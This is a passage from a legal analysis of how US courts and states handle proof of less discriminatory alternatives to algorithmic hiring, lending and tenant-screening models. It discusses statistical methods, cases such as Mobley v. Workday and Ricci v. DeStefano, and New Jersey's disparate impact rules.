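Companies often object that the model and its data are trade secrets. A federal judge can still order them to disclose both, and can limit disclosure to the other side's lawyers and experts. But the plaintiff has to persuade the judge to order disclosure, pay the experts and work within restrictions of the kind that slowed even Upstart's monitor.

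Proving that a better model exists is harder when a vendor is involved, because the evidence is then in two places. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, recount that Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through a hiring platform run by the software company Workday. Every employer turned him down, once in less than an hour. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In *Mobley v Workday Inc* (July 2024), a U.S. district court let his disparate impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

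On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday could withhold the data from its own bias tests because attorney-client privilege protected it. Workday also did not have to produce its customers' applicant data, because its contracts gave it no right to obtain that data on demand (summarized in Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*). The plaintiffs had subpoenaed some of the customers directly, and some had replied that the plaintiffs should ask Workday.

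Workday had to produce its reports to the federal government on the makeup of its own workforce because it uses the same tools as its customers. Those reports may show what Workday knew about disparities, but they can't show whether another model would have chosen applicants equally well.

The ruling on privilege matters most for the third step. Beeler relied on Workday's statements that its lawyers had selected the data, that the tests were for legal advice and not for business use, and that no regulator had received the data. Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing. A company that does so could find a less discriminatory alternative and keep the result from plaintiffs. But a defendant that wants to show a court how carefully it searched generally has to give up the privilege. The claim to privilege is also weaker if developers use the tests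 to choose a model, because that is a business purpose.

### Showing that a better model exists

In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) consider a plaintiff who can't afford to train a model as large as the employer's, in a case where the judge refuses access to both the employer's model and its training data. They propose that the plaintiff show that a better model exists without producing it.

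Their method starts from a graph on which every model is a point, with its disparity on one axis and its prediction error on the other. Models of a given size, trained on a given amount of data, can reach only some combinations of the two. The edge of the reachable area is the Pareto frontier. A model on the frontier can't reduce its disparity without predicting worse, so it has no equally good alternative. If the defendant's model f₀ lies away from the frontier, some model f of the same size satisfies

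L(f) ≤ L(f₀) and Δ(f) < Δ(f₀) − δ.

L is the prediction error, Δ is the disparity, and δ is the improvement the plaintiff wants to prove. A large δ suggests that the defendant could easily have found an alternative.

The error measure is binary cross-entropy, which most developers minimize in training. The model gives each person a probability of success, and the loss for that person is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the person succeeds, the loss is 0.11 if the model gave them a 90% chance of success and 2.30 if it gave them 10%. L is the average loss over everyone.

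Δ is the difference between the two groups' average scores. Cen and colleagues present it as a measure of selection rates, but groups with the same average score can have different selection rates. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half the other group scores 0.2 and half scores 0.8. Both averages are 0.5, so Δ is zero, but an employer that interviews everyone above 0.7 would interview nobody from the first group and half of the second. A plaintiff who used this method would still have to translate the result into selection rates.

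### The formula for the frontier

The usual way to find a frontier is to train many models as large as the defendant's, which costs more than training one alternative. Cen and colleagues avoid this with a formula for the frontier's shape. With its terms regrouped and simpler symbols, their upper bound on the loss of a model on the frontier is

L ≤ B − w[s ln q + (1 − s) ln(1 − q)] + (w/2)[(1 − s)q/(1 − q) + s(1 − q)/q] + r, where q = h − Δ.

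Here w is the disadvantaged group's share of applicants, s is the share of that group who would succeed, and h is the other group's average score, so q is the disadvantaged group's average score. The first bracket adds the least loss when q equals s, which is when the group's average score matches its true success rate. The second bracket allows for differences among individuals within the group, and the method ignores the remainder r.

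Suppose a disadvantaged group makes up 40% of applicants and has a success rate of 40%, while the other group's average score is 0.6. A model that scores both groups correctly on average has a gap of 0.2. According to the formula, cutting the gap to 0.1 raises the bound on the loss by only 0.008, but closing it completely raises the bound by 0.066, so most of the increase comes from removing the second half of the gap.

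B is the only term that depends on the size of the model and the amount of data. A bigger model or more data therefore moves the whole curve down without changing its shape. For B, the paper borrows a pattern from research on large language models:

B = C₁ + C₂(1/Nᵃ + 1/nᵇ),

where N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and n is the number of training records. This leaves seven unknown constants: C₁, C₂, a, b, w, s and h.

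The plaintiff's expert would then proceed as follows:

1. Train small models to minimize the loss plus a penalty for disparity, and vary the weight of the penalty so that the models have different gaps.
2. Measure each model's loss and gap on test data, and draw the frontier along the best results.
3. Repeat with other model sizes and amounts of data if the budget allows, and choose the seven constants that fit the results.
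4. Put the size of the defendant's model and training data into the formula, and measure how far the defendant's model is from the resulting curve.

With seven constants to fit, as few as seven small models could be enough. The plaintiff needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the defendant's model and how much data the defendant trained it on. This is far less than access to the model itself, and a judge might order the defendant to provide it where a broader request would fail.

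The plaintiff also needs to know the defendant model's loss. Cen and colleagues expect the defendant to reveal it at the second step, when showing how well its model works. But an employer usually defends a test with a correlation between scores and job performance, not with cross-entropy. Under the Justice Department's looser standard for the second step, the employer might not have to measure anything.

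### How far to trust the extrapolation

The proof assumes that people in the disadvantaged group are less likely to succeed, by a fixed amount on the model's internal scale, and that applicants' other characteristics are unrelated to their group. Under the second assumption, a model that couldn't see an applicant's group would give both groups the same average score, so all the disparity in the theorem comes from models that use group membership directly, which the law restricts. The proof also assumes that the best model of a given size is equally far from perfect prediction everywhere on the frontier, and that its errors shift both groups' average scores equally.

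The paper tested the formula on invented data for 10,000 people with 20 characteristics each. Two characteristics determined a person's group, so the test relaxed the assumption that characteristics and group are unrelated. The researchers trained 300 neural networks at each of four sizes, from 8,080 to 423,040 parameters. The formula matched the frontiers well but imperfectly, and several sets of constants fitted about equally well.

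That took 1,200 models, far more than seven. Seven models would give just enough results to calculate the constants and none to check them. The training data also stayed the same size throughout, so the tests could not show how the frontier moves as data increase. For one of the two synthetic populations, the published constants imply that the largest network, if trained on a million records, would have a negative cross-entropy loss, which is impossible. A plaintiff could reduce this problem by varying the amount of data, as the paper recommends, but an employer's expert would try the same calculation.

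Cen and colleagues call the method conservative because better models than the ones the plaintiff trains almost always exist. That is true of the small models, but the extended curve isn't necessarily conservative, since an error in the constants could put it too low and make the defendant's model look worse than it is. They even suggest choosing a curve that lies entirely below the observed results, which favors the plaintiff. They give no margin of error for the final estimate.

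### Whether a court would call it available

Under Title VII, the employer must have refused to adopt the alternative, and an employer cannot adopt a point on a curve. The estimate is also further from a working alternative than the evidence in *Allen*, where the officers had actual promotion figures and the Seventh Circuit still dismissed their projection as a prediction. A federal judge would first have to find the method reliable enough for an expert to present, and nobody has yet published a test of it on real data.

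The paper describes the limit on an alternative's cost as "undue hardship," a phrase from the law on accommodating religion and disability. Courts in disparate impact cases can reject an alternative even if its cost is much too small to be a hardship.

A housing plaintiff might have a somewhat stronger case. The test under HUD's rule is whether another practice "could" serve the defendant's interests, and the plaintiff doesn't have to show that the defendant refused to adopt it. The plaintiff would still have to persuade a judge that a curve describes a practice.

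Cen and colleagues accept that courts may want more than an estimate, and suggest using it to support a request for further discovery, which is probably its best use. A judge who hesitates to order disclosure of a valuable model may be more willing if an expert can show, at little cost, that an alternative probably exists. The expert could then train an actual model on the defendant's data for the court to evaluate.

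### Testing for an alternative on real records

A plaintiff who gets that far needs to show that the new model's advantage isn't due to chance. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) offers a statistical test for this. The test requires a sample of people with their characteristics, their group, the defendant's decisions about them and what later happened, but it doesn't require knowing how the defendant's model works.

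The test starts by assuming that no better model exists. The analyst splits the sample at random and uses one part to build a candidate model by any method. The analyst then uses the other part to check whether the candidate is more accurate for each of the two groups and has a smaller disparity. The candidate passes only if all three improvements are statistically significant.

A single split would be easy to abuse, because an expert could try many and report only the most favorable. If the splits gave independent results, 20 attempts at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false success 64% of the time. Auerbach and colleagues therefore repeat the process on several splits and require the median p-value to be below 2.5%. A p-value measures how easily chance could produce the observed result. They prove that, with enough splits, this procedure is harder to manipulate than a single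 split.

The researchers applied the test to a commercial algorithm that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues had made the algorithm well known in 2019. It predicted patients' health costs, and the hospital automatically enrolled the 3% with the highest predictions. The data covered 43,202 white and 5,582 Black patients. The researchers measured accuracy by the average number of chronic illnesses that enrolled patients had in the following year, since the program was meant for the sickest people.

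In the first of seven splits of the data, the Black patients enrolled by the hospital's algorithm averaged 6.33 illnesses and the white patients 5.14, so Black patients had to be sicker to get in. A new model trained to predict illness raised the averages to 7.44 and 7.35. The program therefore reached sicker patients in both groups, and the gap fell from 1.19 to 0.09. The median p-value across the seven splits was 0.0001. The test could also establish that a 64% cut in the disparity was possible without loss of accuracy.

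When the researchers instead measured accuracy by the enrolled patients' health costs, keeping the same measure of disparity, they found no statistically reliable improvement. This evidence would therefore not prove an alternative if the hospital persuaded a court that its legitimate purpose was to find expensive patients, though it is very strong if the purpose was to find sick ones. A plaintiff may help the case more by contesting the defendant's stated purpose at the second step than by training better models at the third.

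In its basic form, the test is stricter than most legal standards because it requires an improvement for both groups, so a candidate exactly as accurate as the defendant's model fails. But the analyst can set the required change in accuracy below zero, for example to accept a candidate up to 1% less accurate, which is another form of the performance tolerance ε. A plaintiff can fail the test simply because the sample is small, so failure is weak evidence that no alternative exists.

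The hospital knew how many illnesses every patient developed, including patients who weren't enrolled. Few lenders or employers have comparable data on the people they rejected, and the test can't supply those missing outcomes.

But when the data are good enough, this method is a much better answer to the objection about availability than an extrapolated curve. Although the test does not select a single model, the analyst can run the successful method on the whole sample and present the resulting model to the defendant, who can adopt or refuse it.

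### The argument that algorithms make proof easier

Kim and Eisler, two law professors, argue that algorithms are no harder to challenge than people, contrary to the common view. A manager's judgment, they argue, is also a black box. It varies with mood and fatigue, and nobody can rerun it on the same applicants. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, so an expert can run it on thousands of applications and measure the disparity without understanding how it works.

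Their best legal example is *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), in which about 1.5 million women tried to sue together over pay and promotions. The Supreme Court held that they had not identified a common practice, because thousands of managers had each used their own discretion. In *Mobley*, by contrast, the judge described Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy" that applied to everyone in the proposed group.

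The professors make the same argument about alternatives. An expert can remove an input from a model, retrain it on more representative data or substitute a simpler model, and then measure the difference, whereas a plaintiff can't propose a redesign of how a manager thinks. The searches by Upstart's monitor and the CFPB's examiners support the argument.

Kim and Eisler accept that few such lawsuits have succeeded, but they blame a lack of information rather than the law. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm screened them, and they see only their own result. Kim and Eisler propose testing systems with fictitious applications, requiring employers, lenders and landlords to report outcomes by group, and giving regulators a right to see aggregate results.

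These reforms would mostly help plaintiffs at the first step. Fictitious applicants can reveal that a tool scores one group lower, but they have no job performance, so they can't show whether a different tool would predict it as well. Outcome reports would show whom employers selected, but not how well those people did the job. The third step requires evidence of both disparity and performance, and the professors' plan would supply little about performance. They are right that an algorithm makes an alternative easier to test, but a plaintiff still needs data to test it on.

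The claim that an algorithm is a single, uniform process fits some products better than others. Many vendors let customers choose the settings, and a person may make the final decision. In those cases, the plaintiff has to show which part of the process caused the disparity and who was responsible for it.

### How far the lawsuits have got

That problem decided *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic*. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail, who had suffered a serious brain injury, to move into her apartment building in Connecticut. In April 2016 the building's manager, WinnResidential, rejected him after CrimSAFE, a CoreLogic screening product, found a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. The charge was later withdrawn, and Mikhail moved in more than a year after the rejection.

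Arroyo and a local fair housing group sued CoreLogic in 2018. According to *Connecticut Fair Housing Center et al v CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions*, a page by Cohen Milstein, one of their law firms, the judge found before trial that there was enough statistical evidence of a disparity to hold one, and rejected a business justification CoreLogic had offered. But after a ten-day trial, the judge ruled in 2023 that CoreLogic had not itself denied anyone housing.

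The Second Circuit upheld that result in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* on February 20, 2026. The court held that screening companies are not exempt from the Fair Housing Act, but that Arroyo had failed at the first step because CoreLogic did not directly cause the rejection. WinnResidential had chosen which kinds of records counted and how far back to look, and it made the final decision. The court also dismissed the fair housing group's claim, holding that an organization can't gain the right to sue by spending money to oppose a practice.

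The plaintiffs had an alternative that required no modeling, which was for CoreLogic to leave out old records and charges that never led to a conviction. The Second Circuit treated this only as an argument about causation, and answered that offering landlords records that federal law allows them to see does not violate the Act. It did not consider whether the narrower search would have served landlords' needs.

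The decision may not protect a vendor that designs its own score, because that vendor decides what counts against an applicant, whereas CrimSAFE filtered records by the landlord's criteria. But if a court treats the landlord as the only cause, the tenant has to sue the landlord, who has never seen how the model works, and get the evidence from a vendor that isn't a party to the case.

SafeRent, another tenant-screening company, does sell such a score. *A Home for Digital Equity*, a law review article, cites the suit against it and *CoreLogic* as examples of this new kind of litigation. In *Louis v. SafeRent*, Black and Hispanic renters in Massachusetts said that the score relied on credit history and ignored the housing vouchers that would pay much of their rent. In 2023 a federal judge let their fair housing claim against SafeRent proceed, and in November 2024 the court approved a settlement.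 SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million and, for five years, to stop scoring applicants with vouchers unless an outside party had validated the score. The renters obtained a different practice without having to prove at the third step that it would work as well.

*Mobley* is still in progress. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let the age claims go forward as a collective action, which people aged 40 or older can choose to join, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class* reported. In March 2026 she refused to dismiss those claims, according to MLex's *Workday partly loses bid to dismiss US discrimination claims over AI hiring* (2026). In the latest ruling listed in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, on July 6, 2026, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether job applicants can bring such claims.

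No court has ruled on whether a better model existed in any of the three cases. The age claims, which are the largest part of *Mobley*, can't lead to such a ruling because they have no third step. An alternative could matter to the race claims under Title VII, but the plaintiffs would need applicant data to prove one. Workday doesn't have to produce that data, and some of its customers have told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday.

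## Whether developers should have to search first

Under federal law the plaintiff nearly always has to prove a less discriminatory alternative, and nearly always fails. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Less Discriminatory Alternative*, the lawyers King and Wang found 40 to 50 employment cases in which plaintiffs tried and lost, and none in which a plaintiff ultimately won. Both work at Littler Mendelson, a firm that represents employers, yet they conclude that employers and software developers should lead the search for alternatives. Few workers have the money, data or training to design a hiring test.

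Many of these plaintiffs proposed an alternative but had no measurements to support it. In *Contreras v. City of Los Angeles* (1981), Hispanic auditors proposed oral exams instead of written ones. They showed that oral exams would exclude fewer Hispanic applicants, but not that oral exams would meet the city's standards for hiring on merit. In *Zamlen v. City of Cleveland* (1990), women who wanted to become firefighters proposed a different way of scoring the entrance exam. The highest-scoring woman had ranked 334th and the city hired about 40 people a year, so the Sixth Circuit doubted that the new scoring would get any woman hired. In *Chicago Teachers Union v. Board of Education* (2021), the plaintiffs said the school board could have avoided layoffs by using other money, but did not explain where that money would come from.

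King and Wang's count slightly understates plaintiffs' success, because the officers in *Brown v. City of Chicago* proved an alternative. It is also indirect evidence of what employers do, since it leaves out companies that settle or change their tests after a complaint. But plaintiffs have won so few times in 50 years that employers have little reason to fear the third step.

### The argument for a duty to search

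Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) propose requiring the defendant to show that it looked for a less discriminatory model before using its own. They make the proposal in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, the full version of their article on the duty to search, and limit it to models that companies build from data and use in employment, housing and credit.

They start from model multiplicity. For most practices, nobody knows whether a better alternative exists, so lawmakers have hesitated to make defendants prove that none does. But they argue that a court can safely assume a prediction model has a less discriminatory alternative. The remaining question is how much a developer should spend on finding it.

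A developer who looks only at accuracy is unlikely to find a less discriminatory model by accident. Black and colleagues cite a vendor called FairPlay, which found no suitable alternatives for lenders in 100 searches but found some in 300.

The developer can also search for a less discriminatory alternative more easily than anyone else, because it already compares many candidate models. A plaintiff could start searching only after the model had been used to reject people.

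The last premise concerns the second step of the legal test, where the defendant must prove business necessity. Black and colleagues think it makes little sense to call a model necessary if a reasonable search would have found an equally effective one with a smaller disparity. They conclude that proof of a reasonable search should be part of the defendant's case.

The first premise is weaker than it looks because even if an alternative almost always exists, it may be only trivially better. If the best available model reduces a 20-point gap to 19.9 points, few judges would call the original model unnecessary. The proposal partly avoids this problem by requiring a reasonable effort instead of a particular result.

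### What would change in a lawsuit

Suppose a Black applicant proves that a lender's model approves Black applicants less often than white ones. Under any version of the second step, the lender would have to show that the model serves a legitimate need. The proposal would also require the lender to justify its measure of performance and its tolerance ε, and to produce evidence of its search, such as tests of how different combinations of inputs changed the gap. The applicant could respond that the lender had skipped inexpensive and obvious steps. If the judge agreed, the lender would lose even though the applicant had not identified a better model.

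The third step would remain, so a plaintiff could still offer an alternative that a reasonable search had missed, especially a completely different way of meeting the same need. In a footnote, Black and colleagues suggest that a company that had followed best practices would have to adopt the alternative but would not be liable for discrimination. That is milder than Title VII, under which the third step is a separate way to establish liability.

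In 2019, Matthew Scherer, Allan King (of King and Wang) and Marko Mrkonich drew a different conclusion from model multiplicity. They thought it unfair to hold an employer liable for missing a better model, because no developer can be sure of finding the best one. Under their proposal, a plaintiff could win at the third step only by proving that the employer had considered and rejected a less discriminatory model, but a court could still order the employer to change its model for the future.

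The table compares these rules for an employer whose model is otherwise valid.

| What the employer did | Title VII now | Black and colleagues | Scherer, King and Mrkonich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never searched | Wins unless the plaintiff proves an alternative and a refusal | Loses at the second step | Not liable |
| Searched reasonably and found nothing | Wins unless the plaintiff proves an alternative and a refusal | Passes the second step, but the plaintiff can still prove an alternative | Not liable |
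| Found an alternative and rejected it | At risk if the plaintiff obtains the records | Must prove that it needed the more discriminatory model | Can be liable |

The 2019 rule gives employers a strong reason not to search for alternative models, because they can reject a model only if a search has found one. Title VII also discourages searching, but less strongly. Under a duty to search, employers are safer searching than not searching.

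Records of rejected models would still create some risk for developers. Even after a good-faith search, a rejected model may turn out to do better with actual applicants than the chosen one, as Laufer and colleagues found. Black and colleagues would let the court weigh all the evidence about whether the search was reasonable. Developers would be safer under an explicit rule that courts must judge their choice of model by the measurements they had when they made it.

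The duty would also make it harder to keep searches secret, as Workday did with its bias tests, because a defendant would generally have to give up the privilege to prove it had searched.

### What counts as a reasonable search

At a minimum, a company would need a way to do four things:

1. Obtain or estimate the group each person belongs to.
2. Measure the model's disparity, both before using it and regularly afterward.
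3. Search for alternatives, and record why it stopped.
4. Decide when to adopt an alternative, and put it into use.

The company would repeat the search whenever it retrained the model or the disparity changed. Black and colleagues accept that Regulation B's limits on asking about race would have to change for lenders to collect that information instead of estimating it.

They suggest looking for alternatives in several places, including the choice of what the model predicts. Research on tax audits found that a model flagged fewer Black and lower-income people for audit when it predicted how much income they had failed to report, not just whether they had broken the rules. The easiest step is to choose the model with the least disparity when several are equally accurate.

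Cost would limit the search, though a larger disparity would justify a more extensive one. A company could not count as a cost the money it had already spent on a model built without regard to disparities. It would have to take any step that paid for itself, such as collecting new data that reduced the disparity and raised accuracy enough to cover the expense. Beyond that, it would have to follow practices that independent research supports and other companies can manage.

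This leaves a lot to the judge. If 100 searches were normal in an industry, a lender that stopped there might pass even though 300 would have found an alternative. The reference to research helps, because lenders could not defend a weak method just by saying everyone used it. But a small landlord or employer would have little idea in advance how much searching was enough.

Black and colleagues would still require a defendant that had searched for alternatives to prove that its model was valid, and they would rule out some models entirely. Tenant screening systems, for example, rely on eviction, criminal and credit records, which they consider tainted by past discrimination. They also worry that companies will define performance as something vague, such as net revenue, and use it to reject every alternative.

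A documented search may still help a developer in court. In *Clady v. County of Los Angeles* (1985), Black and Hispanic firefighter candidates challenged the county's exams. The county had surveyed the exams of more than 100 other counties and cities, as well as professionally developed tests. The Ninth Circuit called the search "extensive" and rejected the candidates' alternatives, according to King and Wang. The search helped the county, but it may not have decided the case, because the candidates' evidence was weak.

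### Whether Title VII allows it

The defendant has to prove only what it did to search, so the duty doesn't make it prove a negative, as defendants will say it does. This is the main difference from *Lorillard*. It also weakens the argument from the structure of the 1991 Act, because the plaintiff would still need the third step for any alternative that a reasonable search had missed.

The wording of the Act is a bigger obstacle. An employer must demonstrate that "the challenged practice" is job related and consistent with business necessity, and the Act does not mention a search. Suppose two employers use the same test, no better one exists, and only one of them looked for alternatives. Under the proposal, the employer that didn't look could lose, although the test is just as necessary for both.

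A court could avoid this result by treating the search as evidence of necessity instead of a separate requirement. The employer has the burden of persuasion at the second step, and an employer that never compared its model with any other has less evidence to offer. It could still prove necessity with other evidence. This approach is easier to fit into the Act and resembles that of the Uniform Guidelines.

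King and Wang base another objection on *Furnco Construction v. Waters* (1978). Two months before the Guidelines appeared, the Supreme Court held in that case that an employer did not have to choose the hiring method that considered the most minority applicants. They found no case that reconciled *Furnco* with the Guidelines. But *Furnco* was a disparate treatment case, so it has little bearing on business necessity, and the proposed duty to search would not require the least discriminatory method either.

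When Black and colleagues wrote, no court had ruled on their proposal. They hoped the EEOC, HUD and the CFPB would write it into guidance and regulations. All three agencies have since moved in the opposite direction, and the Justice Department's 2026 standard for business necessity would leave little room for a search requirement. For now, any duty to search depends on judges and the states.

### Letting software lead the search

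King and Wang prefer to encourage employers to search voluntarily. An employer would set its software to consider only models that select a minimum share of women from the training records, and then to pick the most accurate of those. They suggest setting the minimum at women's share of the current workforce. They say this is not a hiring quota, because the minimum applies only while the developer is building the model.

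Their suggested limit could leave a large disparity. Suppose women make up 30% of the workforce but half of 1,000 applicants, and the employer has 100 openings. If the applicants resemble the training records, a model that picks 30 women and 70 men meets the limit. But its selection rates are 6% for women and 14% for men, a ratio of 0.43. It would be better to set the limit by comparing selection rates with those of the baseline model.

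King and Wang also overstate what a search can show when they say that an employer whose search finds no alternative can be "reasonably sure" that none exists. The employer can be sure only about the inputs and types of model it tried. Some employers may avoid the method because they fear lawsuits from men, but that legal risk is a separate issue from whether the search works.

### New Jersey's rules

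New Jersey has gone furthest in writing the burden of proof into state law. The Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025), which implement the state's Law Against Discrimination, took effect on December 15, 2025.

In employment cases, the worker must prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, as under Title VII. But the worker doesn't have to prove that the employer refused to adopt it, and the alternative only has to achieve the same interest, even if it is less effective.

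New Jersey's draft rules had required an "equally effective" alternative. The American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey and the state bar association objected, and in November 2024 the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights (2024) proposed dropping the phrase. When it adopted the change, the Division explained that an alternative may take somewhat more labor, time or money than the current practice. The Division also had to match HUD's standard, which does not include the phrase, to stay certified as HUD's partner in enforcing housing law.

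The two alternatives in the earlier hiring example, one costing $200 more per applicant and the other predicting performance slightly less well, would therefore both have a good chance in New Jersey. *New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules* (Boudjalis, 2026) warns employers that a test validated to Title VII standards may not be enough. But the rules don't specify how much worse an alternative may be. *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate Impact Rules* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, suggests that the effect of dropping the phrase is not yet clear.

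In New Jersey housing and home lending cases, the defendant must prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. In the earlier example of a landlord who rejects anyone with a credit score below 650, a rejected applicant would have to prove only the disparity, not that rent history works as well. The landlord would then have to justify the cutoff and rule out alternatives, with evidence that is "not hypothetical or speculative." The Division considers individual review a likely alternative to an automatic cutoff, and that review could include 12 months of on-time rent.

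The New Jersey Bankers Association objected that lenders would have to prove a negative, that no less discriminatory alternative exists. It asked for a duty to search instead. Black and colleagues proposed such a duty to help plaintiffs, but the association preferred it as a lighter burden on lenders. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights refused. A defendant may describe the options it considered and explain its choice, but it must still prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists.

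A mortgage lender that uses a prediction model could find this burden impossible to meet. If a less discriminatory model almost always exists, the lender can almost never prove that none does, and dropping the "equally effective" requirement lets even more models count as alternatives. The Division says only that judges will decide case by case. A judge may accept a thorough search as sufficient proof, which would give the bankers most of what they asked for.

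The Division gave several reasons for treating housing differently. Tenants and borrowers know little about how companies make decisions, and in eviction cases about 90% of landlords have lawyers, compared with fewer than 10% of renters. The Division also relied on a 2004 state appeals court decision about tax credits for low-income housing, which drew on *Huntington*. The Second Circuit later abandoned *Huntington*, but a federal court cannot overrule a state court's interpretation of state law.

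The American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey wanted the same burden in all cases, especially those involving automated tools. The Division declined because it had no precedent outside housing. That is a sound legal reason, but the gap in information between the two sides is about the same in hiring as in housing. A job applicant rejected by software knows as little about it as a tenant knows about a screening score.

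New Jersey's rules come close to requiring companies to test hiring software. Under the rules, an employer's tool "may have a disparate impact" if nobody has adequately tested it, but the lack of a test is not itself illegal. If a company's practice has a disparate impact and relies on a vendor's product, the company must take reasonable steps to ensure that the product complies. The rules also adopt the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, so the advice to look for alternatives should still apply in New Jersey even after the EEOC withdraws its own copy.

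### Other states

California's regulations on automated decisions in employment took effect on October 1, 2025. The state's general regulation on business necessity treats an equally effective alternative as an answer to the employer's defense, which suggests that the worker has to prove there is one. This casts doubt on Allen and Timko's statement, in *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*, that an employer must demonstrate that no less discriminatory alternative would achieve its objective.

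Testing for bias is more accurately described as evidence, though the two consultants call it a defense for employers. Under the regulations, a court can consider whether the employer tested its tool, how good and how recent the tests were, what they found and what the employer did about it. An employer that found a disparity and ignored it could be worse off for having tested. But the lack of any testing can also count against an employer, so California comes fairly close to requiring tests.

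New York amended its Human Rights Law on December 19, 2025, to make clear that a practice can be illegal because of its effects, even without discriminatory intent. Allen and Timko quote the central sentence, which does not assign the burden of proving an alternative.

An Illinois law in force since January 1, 2026, requires employers to tell workers when they use artificial intelligence and bars them from using it if it has the effect of discriminating. The law doesn't require them to test the software or search for alternatives.

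Colorado's 2024 law on artificial intelligence took a broader approach. As first passed, it would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users to assess their systems regularly. The duty of reasonable care resembles the duty to search, though it did not specifically require a search for alternative models. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, to give itself time to rewrite it.

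A state can also impose testing through a settlement. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, test its models, and set up written policies for overseeing them. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its lending model for disparities, and that the model penalized Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at each applicant's college. The settlement binds only Earnest, but it shows other lenders what the state may expect.

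The attorneys general of 14 states, including Massachusetts, California, New York and Illinois but not New Jersey or Colorado, issued joint guidance in September 2026. They recommend that companies and public bodies collect data to make sure their practices are fair. They also state that the guidance creates no obligations beyond existing law, so it doesn't impose a duty to search.

### Federal efforts to override state law

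The EEOC stopped investigating complaints based only on disparate impact after September 30, 2025, as Allen and Timko report, but that does not limit state agencies. But President Trump's April 2025 executive order on disparate impact also addressed state law. It told the attorney general to determine whether federal law overrides state laws that impose disparate impact liability, or whether those laws are unconstitutional.

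In December 2025 President Trump signed another order, telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws on artificial intelligence. The order singled out Colorado's law, claiming it might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

Only Congress or a court can cancel a state law, so neither order can do so. Title VII expressly leaves state discrimination laws in place unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids. Anyone challenging a state law under Title VII would therefore probably have to argue that the state is pushing employers to treat people differently by race or sex.

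## When changing a model to reduce a disparity is itself discrimination

When an employer replaces its hiring model with a less discriminatory one, people the old model would have chosen can sue for disparate treatment, arguing that the employer made the change because of their race or sex. The Supreme Court has considered this argument only for traditional exams, but its ruling is the closest precedent for prediction models.

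### The New Haven exams

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) arose from exams that 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took in late 2003 for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consulting company $100,000 to design the exams. The company interviewed officers, rode along with them and surveyed them about their work, including extra minority firefighters so that the exams would not unintentionally favor white candidates. Under the city's contract with the firefighters' union, a written test counted for 60% of the score and an oral test for 40%. Candidates had three months to study. One of them, Frank Ricci, who is dyslexic, paid a neighbor to record the books on tape and said he studied 8 to 13 hours a day.

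| Exam | White candidates who passed | Black candidates who passed | Hispanic candidates who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

New Haven's charter required the city to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers. With eight openings for lieutenant and seven for captain, the city could consider 17 white and two Hispanic candidates, but no Black candidates.

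Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others threatened to sue if it didn't. After five public meetings, the civil service board split 2 to 2, so the results did not count and nobody got promoted. Ricci, 16 other white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters, 5 to 4. Justice Kennedy started from the premise that the city had rejected the results because the highest scorers were white. Wanting to avoid a disparate impact lawsuit might excuse that decision, but did not make it race-neutral. The firefighters argued that the Court should never accept that excuse, or should accept it only if the exams really were illegal. The city thought a good-faith belief should be enough. The Court chose a standard in between, taken from constitutional cases about affirmative action. The employer needs a "strong basis in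 evidence" that it would be liable for disparate impact if it didn't act.

In New Haven, minority candidates passed the exams at 34 to 59 percent of the white rate, a clear disparity. But a disparity is only the first step in proving disparate impact. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job related, or that it was refusing an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative. The Court found no strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job. The city had never asked the consulting company for the validity report that its contract provided for.

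### Why the city's alternatives failed

The city argued that it could have given the oral test more weight. A formula that combines two test scores is a small prediction model, and changing its weights changes the ranking. Under the 60/40 formula, a candidate with 90 on the written test and 70 on the oral test scores 82, ahead of a candidate with 70 and 90, who scores 78. Under a 30/70 formula, the second candidate leads by 84 to 76. The 30/70 formula would have let the city consider three Black candidates for the open positions.

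But the city had no evidence that the 30/70 formula would identify good officers equally well. The Court presumed that the city and the union had a rational reason for their weights. It added that changing the weights could well have violated Title VII's ban on altering test scores by race.

Another alternative was banding, which meant rounding scores to whole numbers and treating equal numbers as ties. New Haven had once done this, until a state court held that the city charter forbade it. Banding would have let the city consider four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate. The Court left open whether the charter could rule out an alternative under Title VII. It rejected banding because the city would have adopted it after seeing the scores, to make minority candidates' scores look higher.

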